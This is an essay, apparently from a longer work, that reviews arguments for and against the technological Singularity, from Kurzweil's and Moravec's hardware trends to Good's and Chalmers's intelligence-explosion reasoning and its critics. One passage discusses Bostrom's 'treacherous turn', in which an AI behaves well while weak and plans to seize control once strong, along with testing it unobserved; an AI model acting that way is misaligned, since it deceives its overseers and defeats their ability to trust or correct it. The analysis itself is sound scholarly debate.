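In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps build the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it and growth continues. He applies the same reasoning to biological evolution and treats technology as a continuation of it.

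To show that the law held in computing, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This measure worked for both mechanical calculators and microchips, while a transistor count would not have, because the early machines had no transistors.

Kurzweil plotted speed on a logarithmic scale. Each equal step up the scale multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His points curved upward, so growth was faster than exponential. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

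Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added machines, and asked whether Lanier imagined that a calculating device from 1901 could beat a computer from 2001. That comparison doesn't answer Lanier's question, because everyone agrees that computers improved enormously. A forecast also needs the shape of the curve, which calls for statistical tests.

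Kurzweil explains the long trend as a chain of S-curves, the shape that logistic growth makes on a graph. Transistors, for example, took over when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum inside. He counts five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, which covers only the fifth, to end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

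Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who doubts that the Singularity is close, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows exponential growth can't last forever. Pointing this out therefore doesn't answer Kurzweil. The two disagree about when growth will slow. Kurzweil expects present trends to continue more or less unabated until they reach fundamental physical limits, while Aaronson expects human stupidity and greed to get in the way.

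Kurzweil expects the chain of technologies to continue because pressure to find a new method grows as the limits of the old one become apparent. That is plausible for an industry with rich customers, especially one whose companies treated the expected pace as a target. But pressure can't produce a new method that physics doesn't allow. Five technologies also provide only four examples of one replacing another, all in one field.

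Transport is an awkward case because it improved enormously and then slowed down. Kurzweil told Lanier that communication technology now meets many of the needs that transport used to meet, so there is little pressure for a new method. That may be true of business meetings, but goods still have to be physically moved. This kind of explanation could also be used to excuse almost any technology that stops improving. Kurzweil avoids most of the difficulty by limiting his claim to the processing and movement of information.

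Within those limits, Kurzweil has some strong examples. In 1985, he says, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so a plan to finish it in fifteen years looked absurd to them. At a constant pace the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if output doubles every year, it takes a little over thirteen. Assuming a constant pace is the mistake he most wants readers to avoid, and experts do make it.

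Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is harder to support when he applies it to progress in general. Anyone can check how much computing $1,000 buys, but there is no agreed way to measure a year's worth of progress. He forecasts 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, with the first hundred years' worth taking only 25 years. Both figures are right if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first 25 years hold about 67 years' worth and the century about 14,800, though this difference hardly matters to his argument.

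Small changes in the assumption also have enormous effects. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil to mean that one doubling will take fourteen years, the next seven, and so on. After fifteen such steps, in less than 28 years, a doubling would take about eight hours, which Bess finds absurd. Kurzweil's simpler claim of one doubling per decade doesn't produce this result, which requires hyperbolic growth. But his further claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating makes him more vulnerable to the objection.

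### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Predicting when machines will match people requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, as well as data on computer prices. Moravec made a well-known estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and his own field of robot vision had produced programs that did a similar job.

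The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which Moravec writes as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does a similar amount of work for its size, imitating all of it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

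The last step is the most uncertain, because the retina does one specialized job and a program for planning or conversation might not need the same number of instructions per cubic centimeter. Moravec also noted that his figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power needed for very efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons.

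Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could be one thirtieth efficient at chess. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and if his figure for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too.

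Moravec expected machines with human-like performance to make economic sense once their computing hardware cost about $1,000, and he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. An individual AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of that. Computing power would reach that level by 2016 if it doubled every year, or by 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, so his date allowed for some slowing.

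He also attributed AI's disappointing record to weak hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers shared smaller budgets and kept working with machines of about 1 MIPS. The computing power available to these researchers then doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. On this account, AI improves at the same pace as the hardware its researchers use.

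In the peer commentary on the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware determined the pace of progress. If it was the median researcher's computer, he wrote, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would greatly speed up progress. If it was the most powerful machine available to anyone, the forecast date would be much earlier. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass his threshold within about ten years, but he thought nobody would dedicate a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitating one person.

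That assumption hasn't held up well, since AI companies now spend far more than that to train a single model. Moravec gave the reason in his own paper when he pointed out that a factory could train a program on a big computer and copy the result into any number of cheaper robots. This spreads the cost of training over all the copies, so the training no longer has to run on a $1,000 machine.

### Reading off a date

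Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is higher than Moravec's. He says that four approaches, all based on working models of brain regions, give answers between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he uses the top figure to be cautious. One of the models is Moravec's work on the retina, so the two men's estimates are not fully independent and their rough agreement is weaker evidence.

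The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that $1,000 bought a billion (10^9) calculations per second in 2000. Reaching 10^16 means multiplying by ten million, which takes about 23 doublings. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Requirement (calculations per second) | Doublings from 10^9 | One year each | Eighteen months each | Two years each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 | 16.6 | 2017 | 2025 | 2033 |
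| 10^16 | 23.3 | 2023 | 2035 | 2046 |
| 10^19 | 33.2 | 2033 | 2050 | 2066 |

The last row assumes that a machine must copy individual neurons in detail and that this makes the job a thousand times harder. At one doubling a year, underestimating the requirement by that much delays the date by only ten years. This tolerance for error is the method's strongest feature, and it explains why Kurzweil worries so little about the exact requirement. But the forecast is much more sensitive to a modest slowdown in hardware. Doubling every two years instead of every year moves the middle row from 2023 to 2046.

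Kurzweil's own date left little room for such a slowdown. He told Edge in 2001 that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate at the time of a human brain's capacity. From the same starting point, computing power per dollar would have to double roughly every ten months to reach that.

Kurzweil expects the Singularity to come after computers match the brain's speed. John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, summarizes Kurzweil's sequence on his site Fourmilab: hardware equal to a brain for $1,000 around 2020, machines that pass for human in conversation around 2030, and then runaway growth. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil put the Singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in one year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

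Kurzweil picked a level that he thought would be overwhelming, a factor of a billion, and read the year off the curve, which does not change at that point. If machine capacity doubles every year, a factor of a million would have put the Singularity around 2035, and a factor of a trillion around 2055. Choosing a threshold is normal in forecasting, but it makes the year look more precise than it is.

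### The software

Kurzweil himself says that fast hardware without the right programs is just a very fast calculator. Lanier complained that software was brittle and hardly improving, and that believers were waiting for the right software to arrive by a miracle. Kurzweil replied by citing the price and performance of speech recognition software. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a 1,000-word vocabulary and required users to pause between words. By 2001, a $50 program could handle continuous speech and had a 100,000-word vocabulary.

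He nevertheless estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years. At that rate, programmers would become about fourteen times more productive over the 23 years in which he expected hardware to improve ten-million-fold. This gap is a good reason to look for another source of software, and he found one in the brain.

Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail, work out what each of its several hundred regions does, and rewrite those methods as programs. His favorite example was Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used Watts's model as its front end could pick out one speaker against background noise. In 2001 Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the regions within thirty years, and in 2006 he said it would take about twenty.

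He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome contains it. He estimated that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information once repetition is removed, less than a copy of Microsoft Word, although the brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies a process that starts with much randomness and organizes itself through experience. This is a good argument that nobody has to specify a brain connection by connection, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to understand. A short set of instructions can produce very complicated results, and the genome works only inside a living cell that can already read it.

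Moravec expected software to come by a different route. He thought early AI researchers had made a giant mistake in copying only conscious reasoning, and that robots should develop in stages, as animal brains had. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape, a picture in which machines overtake people in one skill after another rather than at a single moment. The flood had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. In another half century it would cover the peaks, labeled locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

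### Kelly's objection and the rule for extending charts

Kevin Kelly's 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, written for his online book The Technium, argues that an exponential curve has no special point at which a Singularity could occur. On an ordinary graph, the curve seems to shoot upward near the right-hand edge. Extending the graph by ten years makes that steep part look flat, and a new steep part appears at the new edge. Someone watching steady exponential growth will therefore always think the Singularity is just ahead.

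Kelly's main example was Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biological and technological history on logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow. The points fall roughly along a straight line, which Kurzweil stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it implied that the Singularity was already happening. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

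A line on the chart can't predict anything because the horizontal axis doesn't include the future. Equal steps along the axis lead from a billion years ago to a hundred million, then ten million, and eventually to a year ago and an hour ago, but no number of steps goes past the present.

Kurzweil agreed with much of this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He wrote that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is not "a discrete event". This is hard to reconcile with his talk of a "knee" in the curve. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past.

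He then said that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic. Even then, he said, the forecaster has to check that technologies exist to continue the trend and that they won't reach their limits.

The rule is sensible, but it means Kurzweil can't use the countdown chart, which spans billions of years, as a forecasting tool. He is left with much shorter trends, such as a century of computer prices. The second condition also means that no trend line is enough by itself. Someone has to judge whether three-dimensional circuits will work, an engineering question on which well-informed people can disagree. But a forecast with such conditions can fail, and the people who made it can find out why, so it is more testable than Kelly's word "faith" suggests.

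Kurzweil replied to the objection that an exponential curve has no special point by arguing that smooth growth can still have sudden effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew by the same percentage, from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and began to change ordinary life. He is right that the effects of growth can have a threshold even when the curve has none. But finding that threshold requires knowing what people do with networks, or with intelligent machines, which the curve doesn't show.

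His concession also weakens one parallel with the Rapture, which Kelly had called almost identical to the hope of the Singularity. The Rapture happens in a moment, whereas Kurzweil describes decades of steady growth. The concession does not answer Kelly's doubt about immortality, since machines could become far more intelligent than people and still be unable to save anyone from death.

### What Kurzweil kept in 2024

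Kurzweil has kept to his main claims. For the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he chose *3 essays on the technological future*, including "We are entering the singularity". The selection comes with a supplement on the mathematics of the law of accelerating returns. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

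Kurzweil's account of software has changed more. The sequel discusses at length deep learning, in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, and the language models that resulted. These systems borrow some general ideas from the brain, but nobody made them by scanning several hundred brain regions and rewriting each one as a program. Kurzweil had already told Lanier that copying the brain wasn't the only route, and in 2006 he likened his analysis of the brain to an existence proof, meaning evidence that suitable software was possible.

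The figure of 10^16 calculations per second was an estimate of what a machine would need to perform the brain's functions by methods similar to the brain's. A network that learns differently may need much more or much less, and training it takes far more computing than running it. The year in which $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second is therefore a less useful guide to when human-level AI will arrive than it seemed in 2005.

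## The reply that rests on a causal argument instead of a trend line

Other proponents of the Singularity argue that a machine able to design better machines would start a self-reinforcing process, regardless of earlier trends. They never relied on the price of computers. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define the intelligence explosion without reference to any doubling time.

### Good's argument, step by step

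I. J. Good described a version of the idea three years before his well-known paper. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and that a little more money would get them "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

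The 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A critic could fairly call that a hope of salvation, but Good's argument doesn't use it. The argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (Definition)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Partly empirical)
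3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. Those machines would design better ones in turn and leave human intelligence far behind. (Empirical)
5. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Empirical)

Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the first four steps of his argument don't depend on the date. He also said the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that people often drop when they quote him.

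The second step is partly an empirical claim, though it sounds like a truism. Designing a computer chip takes experiments, factories and thousands of people dividing the work, as well as thought. A machine could therefore be more intelligent than any single engineer and still make slower progress than the industry that built it.

Good wrote that the explosion in step 4 would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. If people build the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than any they could have built, including itself. But this reasoning doesn't show how much better the next machine would be. The improvement might be 50 percent or a hundredth of a percent.

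### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the argument precisely enough that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

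| Step | Main support | Empirical? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. There will be AI before long | The brain is a machine that people could copy | Yes |
| 2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after | People can usually improve on a method that works | Yes |
| 3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after | More intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines | Yes |
| 4. There will be AI++ | Steps 1 to 3 | No, this is logic |

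The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three terms. The paper does define them, although nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent a person is than a mouse, or for identifying something that exceeds a person by the same amount.

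Chalmers's timescale is much looser than Kurzweil's. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He rejects using hardware trends to predict dates, because he thinks the main obstacle is finding the right software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

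Each step is also conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to stop. This condition could make the argument impossible to refute, since a believer could blame any failure on a defeater. Chalmers reduces this problem by not counting a lack of ability as a defeater. If people try hard for centuries under good conditions and fail, his first premise is false.

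Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain consists of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce will live on such a planet, so their existence is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role because of this objection.

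In his 2012 reply to 26 commentators, Chalmers allowed a century to simulate the brain's individual cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure that matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He said these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science" but found them reasonable. His case for the first premise is an informed judgment about what engineers can do, and no measurements support his estimates.

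The second premise does rely on a past trend, though it is a much weaker generalization than a fitted curve. Chalmers expects a better machine soon after the first human-level one because computer products quickly become obsolete. He notes that this expectation doesn't hold for every method of creating human-level intelligence. Having babies is a reliable method, but nobody knows how to make it produce steadily cleverer people. Copying a brain more accurately has the same limitation, because a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person.

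One popular version of the argument does rest entirely on a trend line. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1985, and Yudkowsky repeated it in 1996 in an essay he later marked obsolete. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. This argument for hyperbolic growth fails if the hardware trend stops or if faster thinking doesn't speed up factory construction. Chalmers points out that machines could become more intelligent without becoming faster, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require this speedup.

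### How Vinge added a date

In his 1993 paper, Vinge quoted Good at length and said he had "captured the essence of the runaway", but he based his predicted date largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware. He gave a range of years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

There is a gap between the hardware trend and Good's argument, because neither can be used to predict when anyone will write the software. Vinge expected many false starts in writing it, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, but he didn't estimate the delay.

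The computing power needed to match a human brain was also uncertain. Vinge reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Some participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger one about 50, so the same growth rate gives dates about 35 years apart.

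Vinge did say what would count against his prediction. If the brain was much more powerful than he assumed, or if machines couldn't think at all, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate increasingly complex chip design. If the Singularity was approaching, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. These last two signs are weak tests, since very good software could produce both without any runaway growth in intelligence.

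In 1993 Vinge also wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because any country that banned the technology would lose out to one that didn't. Chalmers is less sure, and thinks the likeliest obstacle is that people or machines may choose not to build successors. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed with Vinge that the United States wouldn't hold back if a rival might get there first. But this argument from military competition is a claim about politics, which treaties could change, rather than about the cosmic destiny that Kurzweil sometimes invokes.

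In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented the Singularity as one of several scenarios. It required hardware to keep improving exponentially at least long enough to create humanity's successors. In another scenario, hardware and software settled into an equilibrium. Vinge described the Singularity as the scenario he had "been peddling for a long time", and people don't usually talk about an article of faith that way.

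### Yudkowsky's "Apocalyptism" and Bostrom's change of words

Yudkowsky complained in his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that many critics respond to none of these arguments. He imagined someone who reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and concludes that some crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". He called this invented fourth view "Apocalyptism" and described its whole content as "geek religion". He wrote that a real school of thought needs premises separate from its conclusion.

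This is a fair answer to people who say "rapture of the nerds" and offer no further argument. It doesn't answer Geraci, who quoted Moravec and Kurzweil directly, although most of his parallels don't apply to Good's argument. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, one of Chalmers's commentators, traced connections between the Singularity and theology. Chalmers similarly noticed that very few of the theological works Steinhart discussed involve a series of minds that each create a more intelligent successor. Anyone who claims that this idea came from religion still has to identify a religious text as its source.

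In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote about an "intelligence explosion" instead of the "Singularity." He explained that people had used "Singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air of technological utopia, neither of which he needed for his argument. "Intelligence explosion" states the claim more clearly and makes it easier to see that the claim needs evidence about how machines improve.

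### The charge of fideism

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that belief in the Singularity is religious, but their argument doesn't depend on finding resemblances to religion. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, they asked what grounds anyone could have for the belief and concluded that there were none. Paul Bello co-wrote the full version with them, published in 2012.

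They start from the New Testament's definition of faith as being sure of what we hope for and certain of what we do not see. Some claims are both weighty and unseen, because they imply a profound event or being that nobody has yet observed. The return of Christ is one such claim, and the Bringsjords think the arrival of the Singularity within a century is another. They allow three views about when a person should believe such a claim:

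- Rationalists require a deductive argument, and the strictest of them require a proof.
- Empiricists require direct perception of the being or event.
- Fideists hold that a person should believe without evidence, or even against it.

The Bringsjords argue that rationalism doesn't support belief in the Singularity, because the abstract arguments for it fail, and that empiricism doesn't either, because nobody has perceived it. They thought the observable evidence counted against it, since a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine. That leaves fideism, or belief based on faith alone. They note that Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, all religious believers, regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking, and they see even less place for it in engineering.

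This argument depends heavily on its list of options, and most scientific forecasts lie between proof and direct perception. Astronomers, for example, predict next century's eclipses, which nobody has perceived, from laws that people learned by observation and cannot prove like mathematical theorems. The Bringsjords' framework also has moderate and weak forms that accept less than proof, but in the full version they hold that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. That rule is sensible for anyone who wants certainty but less useful for estimating how likely an event is. Suppose a person gives Chalmers's three premises probabilities of 80, 80 and 60 percent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of about 38 percent, which is too low for confident belief but much too high to dismiss.

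Belief based on weak evidence is therefore different from faith, as long as it is no stronger than the evidence allows. Chalmers gave a probability and listed the ways his argument might fail, so "fideist" is the wrong word for him. The word better fits someone who treats the Singularity as certain, as Good nearly did when he wrote "unquestionably."

The remark about toddlers is out of date, since language models now hold fluent conversations. If poor conversation counted against the Singularity, then better conversation must remove that objection and may count slightly in favor. Observations therefore bear on the belief, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is entirely a matter of faith.

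Vinge replied in print to the full version. He wrote that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics, and that science aims to combine reasoning with experiments that rule out as much as possible as quickly as possible. People can rarely do that for future technology, so he recommended considering several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He granted that some of the people involved might be fideists, but he didn't mind, because entrepreneurs with a little unjustified faith produce some wonderful inventions along with their failures.

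He also answered the complaint that nobody had said what superhuman intelligence would be. His minimal case was a machine that could pass for human in conversation and then ran much faster. His critics suggested their own milestone, a program that could write other programs from a simple mathematical description of what they should compute. He said that sounded doable with the software of 2012.

Vinge's reply describes sensible planning well. But watching for signs can support a forecast only if the watchers say beforehand which signs would make them abandon it. Vinge did that for hardware in 1993 but not in this reply, where he said only that he expected automation to keep taking over human abilities barring a disaster or a technological surprise.

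Selmer Bringsjord also objected on mathematical grounds that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered in his 2012 reply that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If mice, apes and Einstein are all equivalent to ordinary computers in this sense, there may be plenty of room above Einstein too. His answer seems right, and the objection would work only if people were already near the top of their class.

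### Uploading and hidden reasons

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has criticized the promise that people will survive as software. She finds nearly the whole religious picture of the afterlife in it and suggests that fear of death may explain its appeal. Her main objection is about identity. If a computer can hold one copy of someone's mind, it can hold two, and the two can then lead different lives. Both have an equal claim to be the original person, but if each is that person, they must also be the same person as each other, which looks absurd.

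Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher who commented on her essay, agreed that the hope of software immortality comes from religion but thought she had worried too much about logic. In his view, people remain themselves through continuous change, so surgeons might preserve someone by gradually replacing the body with electronics, while a computer copy made decades after death would be somebody else.

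Proudfoot's objection is a serious problem for Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his father, but it hardly affects the argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's first premise requires a simulated brain that behaves intelligently, whether or not the person whose brain was simulated survives in the simulation. Proudfoot herself acknowledges that a psychological explanation of the belief doesn't show that the Singularity hypothesis is false.

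In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway, compares people who fear AI to theists who give a standard reply to the problem of evil. Skeptical theists say that God knows vastly more than we do, so when we can't see a good reason for some terrible suffering, we can't conclude that there isn't one. Danaher finds a similar move in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it plans to take control once it is strong. On this view, good behavior so far isn't evidence that the machine is safe. In his post for IEET, Danaher lists three similarities. Both positions rely on a great difference between humans and a superior mind, both use it to block an ordinary inference from experience, and critics can say of both that blocking such inferences has severe consequences. If good behavior can't reassure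 us about a machine, it is hard to say what could. Danaher leaves open whether this refutes the pessimists or gives people another reason to join them.

The best reply is that Bostrom gives a specific reason for discounting the evidence. A fraudulent company would make sure its accounts looked tidy for an inspection, so auditors look for evidence that is harder to fake. Engineers can do the same with an AI by examining its internal workings or testing it when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Skeptical theists can't test God in either way. The comparison does apply to anyone who says that no possible test could count in a machine's favor, but it concerns how dangerous superintelligence would be, not whether it is coming.

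### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, addresses the third premise rather than religion. He argues that the hypothesis relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for doubting it.

The assumption that matters most is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the machines one can design. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers. What happens next depends on how the gain changes from one generation to the next:

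| Gain in successive generations | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 100 times the starting level after 49 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | No ceiling, but reaching 100 times takes about 60 billion billion generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | Never more than about 1.21 times the starting level |

In all three rows, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but only the first row is an explosion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains in his commentary on Chalmers. Chalmers answered that his proof assumes a minimum gain at every step. That assumption keeps the proof valid but leaves open whether real machines would achieve that gain. Chalmers thought the prospects for a full Singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had concentrated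 on it.

He supports this by arguing that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who gave us the computer, while an average person designs nothing important. But Turing built on the work of generations of mathematicians, and many engineers had to turn his ideas into machines. The example also compares people at one time, so it doesn't show that a designer slightly better than Turing would produce another designer better by the same margin, and so on for 49 generations.

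Chalmers reports a parody that shows the difficulty. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested defining a "superteacher" as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, likely in part because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because pupils' brains have limits. A defender of Good has to show that designing machines differs from teaching in these respects. It plausibly does, because an engineer can give a machine more memory or change how it learns, while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

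Chalmers's best reply to doubts about growth is that the explosion doesn't have to go on forever or come from greater intelligence alone. A system that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its parts was more intelligent than a gifted physicist. This makes the conclusion much easier to defend. But the system's speed and the number of its parts depend on how many computers there are and how fast they run, so the argument again requires a forecast about hardware, which it was supposed to avoid.

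### Putting a number on the feedback

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows a quantity from nuclear physics to express what the different sides were predicting. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. For AI, k would stand for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He describes three cases.

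If k is below 1, the process fizzles out. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step of progress, so the return on w units of work might be only the natural logarithm of w. For 1,000 units of work, the return is about 6.908 units, and reinvesting all of it raises the return to only about 6.915.

If k is slightly above 1, progress speeds up gradually. The world economy already behaves this way. People have invested the results of their discoveries in further discoveries for many decades, and growth has stayed roughly exponential. A single AI would be small compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy might eventually take between a month and a year to double.

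If k is well above 1, an explosion follows. Yudkowsky's evidence for this case is that evolution didn't take longer and longer to produce each step in human intelligence. He adds that people have never been able to use science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so human economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast an AI would improve.

The first nuclear reactor also shows that a reaction can sustain itself without being fast. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached a k of 1.0006 in December 1942, but its neutron level doubled only about every two minutes because a few neutrons were delayed. If the same k had applied to the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, the length of each cycle depends on how long it takes to run experiments, train a model and build chips. A machine that could improve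 itself just by rewriting its own code might avoid most of those delays, while one that needed a new chip factory for each improvement would wait years.

### How far anyone can test it

In 1993, Vinge's best examples of machines helping to design machines were programs that did low-level drudgery for engineers. Language models can now write working software, including software for AI research, so people can look directly for AI that helps to improve AI. Chalmers's version of the argument suits this well because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. It requires one ability that helps to increase itself, and his example is programming. If models that program better help their makers build models that program better still, and the gains don't shrink, programming ability will grow explosively. Researchers would then have to check separately whether other abilities, such as scientific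 reasoning, improve too.

The share of the work that machines do is a poor measure of this feedback. Suppose an AI takes over a quarter of the steps in a research project and does them instantly, while people do the rest one after another at their old pace. The project takes three quarters as long as before, so research goes only a third faster. The AI would have to take over half the steps to double the speed and nine tenths to multiply it by ten. The gains would be smaller still if each experiment had to wait for scarce computers.

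Companies can also improve their models by hiring more researchers and buying more chips, and on a chart those gains look the same as gains that came from the models themselves. Estimating k therefore requires comparing similar projects with and without AI help, then checking whether the next generation of models adds at least as much as the last one did for the same human effort and computing power.

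A result below 1 would count against an explosion now but wouldn't rule one out later, because k can change. Fermi's pile was below the threshold until his team had added enough uranium, and the neutron count leveled off many times before it kept rising. A believer can respond to every disappointing measurement by saying that k may still rise, which makes the causal argument as hard to refute as any prophecy. Fermi avoided this problem because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that nobody understood intelligence well enough for a calculation like that, and listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people probably can't know.

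## How sociologists and historians explain the trend lines

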